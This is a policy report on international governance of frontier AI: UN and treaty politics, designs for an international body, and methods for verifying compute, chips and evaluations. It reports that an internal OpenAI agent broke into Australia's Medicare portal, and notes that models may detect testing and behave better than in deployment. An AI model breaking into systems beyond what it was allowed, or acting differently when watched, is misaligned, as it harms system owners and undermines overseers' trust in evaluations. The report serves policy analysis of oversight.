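The United States now opposes a UN role, but in March 2024, under President Joe Biden, it sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus. The Trump administration fears that an international body would slow American companies or give rivals a say over them, and it prefers promises from the companies. In September 2026 Trump gathered executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

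The American objection has some merit, because a UN body could include governments that want to use AI for censorship or to obtain American technology, and each would have a vote. But this is an argument about how to design the body and limit its powers, and it does not address the complaint of a country whose servers an American AI agent has broken into. The administration has also accepted some international cooperation, through a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents.

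China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. It has often sided with developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping these countries build AI capacity. China also has an interest in rules against technology blocs, because American export controls limit its access to advanced chips.

China has also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, the city China suggested for the headquarters. China said the organisation would coordinate AI policies and technical standards and share the technology with poorer countries. The proposal is compatible with support for the UN if the organisation concentrates on training, equipment and standards, but it could also become a rival forum in which China has more influence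 than it would at the UN. The United States would be unlikely to join, so the organisation could not by itself set rules for both leading AI powers.

Many middle powers, such as Canada, Finland, Norway and Singapore, want common standards because they depend on models they neither build nor control. A company might also leave a small market if its national rules became too strict. Middle powers disagree about which forum should set the standards. France wants states to write rules within the UN, but it also hosted the much smaller Paris meeting and invited companies to sign. Singapore wants any lasting arrangement to give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models.

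The UN is the only forum on AI in which many developing countries take part. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them. Developing countries' demands go beyond safety. In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, so that poorer countries could share basic computing power.

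A treaty that only restricted frontier models would offer developing countries protection from accidents but no access to the technology. They may therefore ask for computing power, training or money in return for their support. Rich countries would have to give up some resources in such a bargain, but it would give developing countries a reason to enforce the rules.

Companies disagree too. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for international standards, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Common rules could make a cautious developer less afraid of falling behind a competitor that spent nothing on safety. They could also protect established companies if only the largest could afford the tests. Governments have good reason to listen to the companies, which understand the models best, but the summer's incidents are a reason not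 to let the companies write the rules.

### The Council of Europe's convention

A binding international treaty on AI already exists outside the UN. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

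Parties to the convention must make sure AI systems respect human rights and democratic institutions. They have to assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a ban. These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", so two parties can treat the same developer differently.

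Much of what makes frontier AI dangerous falls outside the treaty:

- National defence is excluded completely.
- A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

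The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system, so the research exclusion might have covered it. A government could argue that an agent loose on the internet threatens people's privacy and therefore falls under the exclusion's exception for testing. But the convention has no court to settle the dispute. The parties must seek a solution through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, which may include the convention's conference of member states. Neither side can force the other to accept a judge or arbitrator.

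The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it; signatures alone do not make it binding. At the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, it had not taken effect. The United States signed under Biden, and Trump seems very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the treaty. China took no part in the negotiations, and countries that did not negotiate the convention can join only by invitation, once it is in force and all its parties agree.

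The convention can still be useful because it gives courts and lawmakers a common set of principles. But its main lesson for frontier AI is that even a relatively like-minded group that included the United States could agree on binding duties only after leaving out defence, most security activities and much of the research stage.

### Is universal membership worth the delay?

Supporters of the UN argue that a rule has more legitimacy if every affected state had a chance to shape it. The argument is practical as well as moral, because AI incidents can happen anywhere and investigators may need help from governments that have no developers. If only rich countries write the rules, other countries may see the rules as a way to keep the technology from them. A company could also escape the rules by moving its data centres to a country that had never accepted them.

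Critics reply that the UN is too slow. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, wrote after the Council's 2025 debate on AI that many UN procedures dated from an age of telegrams. The history of resolution 79/325 supports the criticism. The Panel's first report came almost two years after the Compact, while the Paris signatories produced their declaration less than seven weeks after the Security Council briefing. Negotiators also weakened the resolution by dropping the plan for a governance text.

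But this comparison is partly unfair, because writing a declaration is much easier than building an institution. Even with fewer than sixty governments taking part, the Council of Europe needed about two years to draft its convention and then had to wait for ratifications. Small groups can also write vague texts. In Paris, nine governments could agree only to explore a mechanism for incidents, and the twenty countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal only asked others to explore an institution.

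The texts are therefore vague more because of what states are unwilling to give up than because of how many states take part. A larger membership adds other demands, such as technology transfer, and more ways to delay, but it does not explain why the United States rejects an international regulator or why states keep their military systems out of every text.

Universal membership also adds least to a rule's legitimacy in the states whose compliance matters most. The United States and China, which have direct authority over most of the leading developers, could ignore a General Assembly resolution they opposed. A rule that both accepted would cover most frontier models even if a hundred other states stayed out.

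The two approaches can be combined. The United States, China and a few other governments could first agree on technical rules, then bring them to the UN, where other countries could amend them, sign up to them and help enforce them. This would be faster than starting with 193 delegations, but developing countries would have reason to resent being handed a nearly finished text. They would be more likely to accept it if the Panel had already supplied evidence they trusted, and if they received a share of the technology in return.

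## Designs for an international body on frontier AI

The governments that called for a new AI institution in 2026 said little about how it would vote, what it could inspect or who would pay for it. Researchers have proposed more detailed designs, mostly by adapting existing institutions. Any design has to deal with two obstacles that *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick and Singer, 2026) identifies for the UN: the United States and China are rivals in this technology, and private companies hold most of the capability.

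### From the 2024 advisory body to draft treaties

In 2023 António Guterres appointed a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a small AI office in the Secretariat, as well as the scientific panel and the policy dialogue that the General Assembly later created. The body did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage, but it thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It left governments to judge when that point had come.

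Some later proposals stay close to that view. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes measures that need no new agency. It asks the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024. It also calls for independent tests before a model's release, a trust fund to help poorer countries take part, and small trials in which several countries' regulators work together.

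Other proposals go much further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty under which national AI safety institutes would jointly oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty would halt frontier training, possibly for decades.

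The table compares five designs. For each of the first four, it gives the voting, dispute and funding rules of a similar existing body: the IAEA, the aviation agency ICAO, the European physics laboratory CERN and the UN climate convention.

| Design | Members | Voting | Power over developers | Disputes | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency (IAEA) | Nearly all states | Majority of a 35-state board on most matters | Inspectors enter sites under agreements with governments | Board reports a breach to the Security Council | Dues and voluntary contributions |
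| Certifier of regulators (ICAO) | Open to all states | Two-thirds of a 36-state council for new standards | None directly; national regulators act | Council decides; appeal to the International Court of Justice | Dues |
| Joint project (CERN) | States that join and pay | One vote each, mostly by simple majority | None over outsiders | International Court of Justice, unless members choose another method | Dues based on national income |
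| Framework convention (climate) | Nearly all states | Consensus | Whatever a later protocol provides | Negotiation, then non-binding conciliation | Dues and voluntary funds |
| Halt treaty (2025 draft) | Open to all states, led by the United States and China | Both leaders must agree | Bans large training runs; approves and monitors medium ones | The two leaders decide | Dues from the leaders |

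### An inspection agency

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. The international authority they described would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers release their systems.

The IAEA works through agreements with governments. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. If the figures do not match and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the government to the Security Council. An AI agency could monitor chips and training runs in a similar way. Governments would declare their large data centres, developers would keep records of what the chips did, and inspectors would compare those records with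 their own measurements.

An AI inspection system copied directly from the nuclear one would miss its main targets. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspection only at sites they volunteer, while most countries without nuclear weapons have to open all their nuclear material to inspectors. In AI, the leading powers most need inspecting, so they would have to accept obligations that they have refused in the nuclear field.

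Inspectors would also see valuable secrets. To judge whether a training run is safe, an inspector may have to read its code and data, and would leave knowing any new training method they reveal. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to get hold of leading companies' technology. An agency can log what inspectors read, forbid them to remove storage devices and let governments reject individual inspectors. These precautions make theft harder, but they also give a government that has something to hide more ways to obstruct an inspection.

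### A certifier of national regulators

Trager and colleagues try to avoid the problem of secrets by keeping foreign inspectors away from companies. Their International AI Organization would certify countries instead. It would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country's own regulator licenses and monitors the developers on its territory.
3. The organisation checks whether the regulator does its job, and certifies the country if it does.
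4. Certified countries refuse to import goods that have AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

The board would include states with frontier developers, states without them, technical experts and civil society. A country with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. The design leaves out military and intelligence systems because agreement on those is expected to take longer.

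States often hesitate to punish a rule-breaker because each hopes that others will do it. Trager and colleagues' best idea is to make a ban on trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with such a country would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

The certifier depends heavily on honest regulators. A government whose economy relies on one large AI company has a strong reason to regulate it leniently, and the certifier might see only the regulator's account of what the company did. Aviation regulators face a similar temptation, but crashes are public, whereas an AI company may be able to keep a dangerous training run secret.

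Latecomers may also see the certifier as a cartel. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) combines certification with a non-proliferation regime for chips, which would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced ones. The ban would give countries a powerful reason to join, but it would also let the few that make advanced chips, or the machines for producing them, decide who may build a competitive AI industry.

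Countries that object may have an alternative. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the body that China has proposed, distinguishes institutions that limit membership to like-minded states for the sake of cohesion from those that admit every country and emphasise sovereignty and development. Among the initiatives that the study maps, only the proposed organisation and a Chinese initiative from 2023 are of the second kind. A country that a Western-led certifier turned away might therefore join the Chinese body, although membership would not by itself give it advanced chips.

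Trager and colleagues answer the objection that such a body would be a cartel by proposing seats for states that have no frontier developers, few burdens on participants and a duty to share safe AI technology. These measures would help, but the critics would be right if a country whose government the leading members disliked met the published standard and still could not buy chips.

### A joint development project

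Governments could also train frontier models together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a very large project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs. One shared project would be easier to secure than several competing ones, and its members would have less reason to cut corners to beat one another.

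People usually compare a joint AI project to CERN, whose 25 member states pay for particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. CERN's annual budget is well under two billion Swiss francs, far less than a leading AI company spends. CERN also publishes its results, but an AI project could not safely do the same with a model that helps people make weapons. The project's members would have to agree on who may use the model and for what, and that decision could matter more than any that CERN's council makes.

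A consortium has no authority over companies that stay outside it. Unless its members banned private training runs above some size, the project would just add another competitor. If only American allies could join, China would have a strong reason to speed up its own work, and poorer countries would again see a cartel. Including China would avoid this, but each government would have to share its most sensitive technology with its main rival.

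Scher and colleagues think a joint project could come much later. Their possible conditions for ending a halt include a globally monitored development project and years of proven success in making AI systems do what people intend.

### A framework convention with protocols

States often start with an agreement on principles because they can't yet agree on limits. The ozone treaties are the most successful example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no chemical limits, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which would follow this pattern. The convention would create a secretariat and a regular conference, and later protocols could cover incident reports, tests or training limits.

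The main weakness is time. Scher and colleagues cite research that found that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as training methods improve. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took a little over seven years to come into force after governments adopted it. Suppose an AI protocol set a limit of 10^26 operations and took seven years. If the trend continued, a developer could by then match a model at the limit with far less computing power:

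10^26 / 3^7 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many operations in about a month at full speed. The treaty would still contain the limit, but many small companies could legally get around it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds all members without another round of ratification. An AI protocol could put its compute threshold in an annex and let members lower it every year in the same way. But each government would have to accept in advance that other countries could tighten the limits on its companies, and the United States and China may be the least willing to do so.

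The climate convention lacks such a rule because its members never agreed on how to vote. They decide by consensus, so any determined group can hold up a decision. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and has since decided to leave the convention itself. Of the five designs, a framework convention on AI would probably attract the most members, but it would have almost no power over developers for its first few years.

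### A treaty that halts frontier training

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the designs. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. It sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal. For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10^23.
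- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance and hand over access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.

These limits are deliberately low. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. The draft therefore lets people hold up to sixteen such chips privately and requires every larger cluster to move into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Companies could keep running existing models there.

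Compute limits alone would soon fail because training methods keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^22 operations would, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

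The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, to which they could admit others. Either government could veto any decision of the technical body that does the daily work. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. This would keep the rules up to date better than any treaty that needs ratification for each change. But other members would have almost no say. They could recommend amendments and attend a conference every three years, while the Council could change the treaty for everyone.

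A government that suspects another of a violation notifies it and the Council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. The Council can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the violator give up hardware.

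The draft allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, as a last resort. A government may take them without the Council's prior approval if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It must publish its reasons, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

Such powers could be abused. A government might attack a rival's ordinary data centre and claim to be preventing superintelligence. If that government were the United States or China, it could veto any finding against itself. The draft could also give authoritarian governments new grounds for monitoring researchers and controlling computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. Their reply depends on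 their forecast that a company will otherwise build superintelligence, and people who doubt that forecast have little reason to accept the surveillance.

The draft may already be partly out of date. It mainly restricts training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research by themselves. Its authors warned that more capable models would require tighter and more intrusive control over how people use them. By November 2026, the head of Anthropic was asking for legal limits on AI systems that build their successors.

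Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement.

### What company leaders proposed in late 2026

The head of Anthropic proposed much narrower rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He suggests that American law require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay is meant to prevent a cycle in which AI systems improve AI systems faster than people can check them.

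In an earlier essay, Amodei also asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. The two governments have since taken a small step by setting up a hotline for AI incidents.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. It deserves an answer even if Amodei is sincere. One answer would be to apply the expensive duties only to the largest training runs.

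In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits.

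A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a text of *N* words the probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p₁* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*)

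A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one in four, so a lower figure means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's text, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a duty to prove safeguards could delay a model. But if the companies set an "evolving" limit for themselves, they could raise it whenever they all wanted to go faster.

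National law could carry out much of this, and an international body would matter mainly where one country's restraint depends on another's.

| Proposal | What one country can do alone | What requires other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators (Amodei) | Nearly all of it, for developers on its territory | Recognition of one another's tests |
| Waiting before a stronger model helps build the next (Amodei) | Impose the wait at home | Evidence that foreign rivals are waiting too |
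| Limits on capability relative to people (OpenAI) | Turn the limit into law at home | A common measure, and someone to apply it to every developer |
| Ban on developing biological weapons with AI (Amodei) | Prosecute offenders at home | A duty on every state to enforce the same ban |
| Notice of serious incidents (both) | Make companies report to their own government | A channel to warn foreign victims |

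Amodei seemed to recognise this when he asked the Security Council for ways to verify commitments. Private agreements between companies have another problem, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The companies would probably need a government's permission first.

### One rule in two designs

Suppose governments want only to require that developers give 30 days' notice before any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The 2025 draft would ban such a run, so assume that the United States and China have raised its thresholds but kept its procedures.

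An American company then trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. It improves the model with another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the company gives no notice. It argues that it carried out two runs, each below the threshold.

**Under the certifier**, states would first have to agree on the standard. An aviation-style voting rule would prevent any single country from vetoing it, but the United States could decline to join. The other members would then have to refuse goods containing American AI, which many of their own companies use every day. The plan could easily fail at this stage, before anyone trained a model.

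If the United States joined, it would need a law requiring the notice. Members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a bill would have to survive a possible presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The law could therefore stall in Washington even if the rest of the world had accepted the standard.

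Suppose Congress passes it, Japan complains about the missing notice, and the American regulator accepts the company's argument about two runs. The certifier can only assess whether the regulator is doing its job. It cannot fine the company or order it to stop. One disputed notice is weak evidence that the regulator is failing, and withdrawing the American certificate over a 30-day notice would disrupt trade in half the world's software. The members would more likely leave the case alone and clarify the standard for next time. That would be a reasonable response to a late notice unless the model was dangerous.

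**The treaty** needs only two governments to draft it, but they are the two that disagree most. It would stall at this stage today, because an American president would have to sign the text and win 67 votes in the Senate, and Trump rejects international control of AI altogether. The certifier could at least begin with a group of smaller states.

Once in force, the treaty would work better than the certifier for a while. Both governments would already receive the monitoring data from the company's chips, so China would quickly learn how many operations the company had used and notify the United States, which would have five days to answer.

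Even with the facts established, the law would be unclear. The draft defines reinforcement learning as a kind of training run and "post-training" as a run that takes place after the first one, so the company could plausibly count two runs. China would ask the Executive Council to find a violation, but the United States could block the finding because the Council decides by consensus and the draft does not require a party to a dispute to abstain. The head of the technical body could immediately lower the threshold to catch similar models, but the United States could let that change lapse after thirty days.

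China could only impose its own sanctions or claim that it was entitled to take Protective Actions. The draft reserves Protective Actions for attempts to build superintelligence, but it presumes that any unauthorised training that breaks its limits has that aim. A missing notice could therefore give China grounds to act. The action would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but no neutral judge would decide whether it was.

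The outcome would be different if the developer were in a third country, such as the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China could agree within days that a violation had occurred, inspect the site and make the developer's government surrender the chips.

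## How an international body could check what AI developers do

In the invented dispute over a missing notice, both governments quickly learned how many operations the American company had used because they had monitoring data under the draft treaty. No inspectorate collects such data today. Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement, through inspection, measurement or records. Many of the tools for doing this with frontier AI are still proposals or prototypes.

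### What inspectors would need to know

Most rules on frontier AI depend on whether a training run took place, how many operations it used, what the model can do, and whether the developer uses the safeguards it promised. Training runs leave physical traces because they need chips and electricity. Abilities and safeguards are harder to check because they depend on software, which a company can copy or change in seconds.

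*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared activity. For declared activity, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training run the developer describes and that its test results are genuine. For undeclared activity, they must account for everything that known data centres did and establish that nobody has a hidden one. This last task is the hardest because it means showing that something does not exist.

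Governments also have to choose claims that somebody can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), discusses how to turn broad goals into such claims. "The developer ran these tests on this version before using it" is much better than "This model is safe", which is too vague. The claim should cover internal models too. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system without the usual safeguards, so a check of the company's public models would have missed it.

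### From a threshold to a number of chips

The number of operations in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

*N* is the number of chips, *s* the operations each can perform per second at full speed, *u* the share of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, perform

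10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

An inspector can also start with a threshold and work out how many chips a developer would need to reach it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares outright bans on training with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Its figures imply about one kilowatt of power per chip.

| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Approximate power |
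|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW |

A year-long run needs only about a quarter as many chips, so a limit on chips means little unless it also covers time.

A chip count can provide evidence that a developer followed the rules as well as evidence that it broke them. At full speed, ten thousand such chips could perform only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so the count alone would rule out a run of 10^26 on those chips in that time. But the same chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, so the treaty would have to specify how to count operations on those numbers. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)".

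A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods become more efficient. The draft halt treaty assumes that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take about 10,700 next year and 1,200 in three years. Governments could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

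Measuring training compute also misses some gains in ability. Reasoning models can gain new abilities without another training run by computing for longer when they answer a question (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

### Chip registers and supply records

A chip register would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Owners would report sales and moves, and inspectors would check samples. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a register highly feasible within a year.

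New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three firms produce the fast memory the chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. If these companies and their governments cooperated, a register could track each chip from the factory to the data centre.

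Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, a million chips could perform 3.1 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, thirty times a limit of 10^26. This is an upper bound, since the missing chips probably have many different owners. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips.

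An inspector could confirm where a chip is by checking its serial number and then having the running chip identify itself with a cryptographic key. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this combination for American export controls, along with live video inspections, which cost less than in-person visits. Chips could also report their rough location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to four years away, because present chips probably cannot protect their keys from a determined government.

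### Satellite images and power records

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and large ones need cooling equipment that is easy to see. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

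The 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size but missed all the smaller ones in a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

An international body could use satellites without permission from the country below, but it would need electricity companies' help to get power records. Both methods produce more false alarms when the sites are smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would flag at most about 13 of them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, so the same test could produce up to 300 false alarms. Millions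 of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

These methods therefore suit a limit of 10^26 operations much better than one of 10^24. Even the higher limit would soon become harder to check. At the assumed rate of progress, a model that now takes 32,000 chips for 90 days would take fewer than 10,000 chips about 13 months from now.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper recommends tracking chips rather than buildings. This seems right, with satellites used to check governments' declarations.

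### On-site inspection

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers, look for tampering and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors cannot yet carry out the most demanding kind of audit, which adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

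Inspectors could also live beside a site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left. If fifty AI data centres each needed thirty inspectors at $300,000 a year, the staff would cost $450 million a year, which is a large sum for a UN body but a small one for the companies that own the data centres.

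The main limit of a visit is that inspectors can see the chips but not what the chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one.

### Devices that report or limit chip use

Hardware could help inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside AI chips, "taps" that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The features inside chips could reveal the most, but a government would have to trust the manufacturer, which may be in a rival country. Companies could fit some taps and sensors to the chips they already have.

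A device could also restrict what chips do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with only slow connections between the groups. Each group could still answer text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the developer's code. But the slow connections might also hamper legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods could make the limit less effective.

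A more flexible option is to place a small secure computer next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if somebody opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Building the same security into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years, and new chips take more than a year to make up a large part of the world's supply.

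Experts disagree about whether such hardware would be secure enough for use between governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to produce it at scale, to "total impossibility". Governments could not plan a treaty around estimates this far apart, but they could afford to find out which is right, since even several failed projects would cost far less than one large data centre.

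### Training records

A data centre could log its work and let inspectors check the log by repeating part of it elsewhere. If the results match, the chips probably did what the operator declared. Suppose 5% of the entries are false and inspectors repeat 60 entries chosen at random. The probability that they find at least one false entry is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

This assumes that every false entry fails the check, which nobody can yet guarantee. Baker and colleagues list detecting misleading code and data as an open research problem.

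Inspectors would then compare the confirmed work with what the chips could have done. Ten thousand chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors confirm 95% of those hours as permitted work, the chips could have performed at most 3.9 × 10^24 operations in the remaining hours, even at full speed. That rules out a hidden run of 10^25 operations on those chips, but not one of 10^24.

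The method needs a data centre that both sides trust with sensitive code, and the United States and China have none. National laws could at least produce some of the records. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to disclose evidence about their risk management and lets government bodies verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

### Shared evaluations

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Another government can rely on an evaluation only if it knows that the developer supplied the right model, that neither side could steal or tamper with anything, and that the test measures something useful.

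Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, helps with the first two problems. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions. A protected part of the chip runs code that both have approved and releases only the result. Inspectors could also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this already works for some checks but is probably not secure against every government.

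Hardware cannot solve the third problem. MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that a filter is installed, but it is much harder to show that nobody can get around it.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. This may not change their behavior, but if it makes them behave better, good test results are weak evidence of how they will behave for customers or inside the company. Evaluators could compare the results with records of real use, but these contain customers' private data and are available only after the model is in use.

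### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a secret training run that satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement because they need no new technology. Employees would need a confidential channel to the international body, legal protection and perhaps a safe country to move to. The Paris signatories have already promised confidential channels, but reporting to one's own government is little use if that government ordered the violation.

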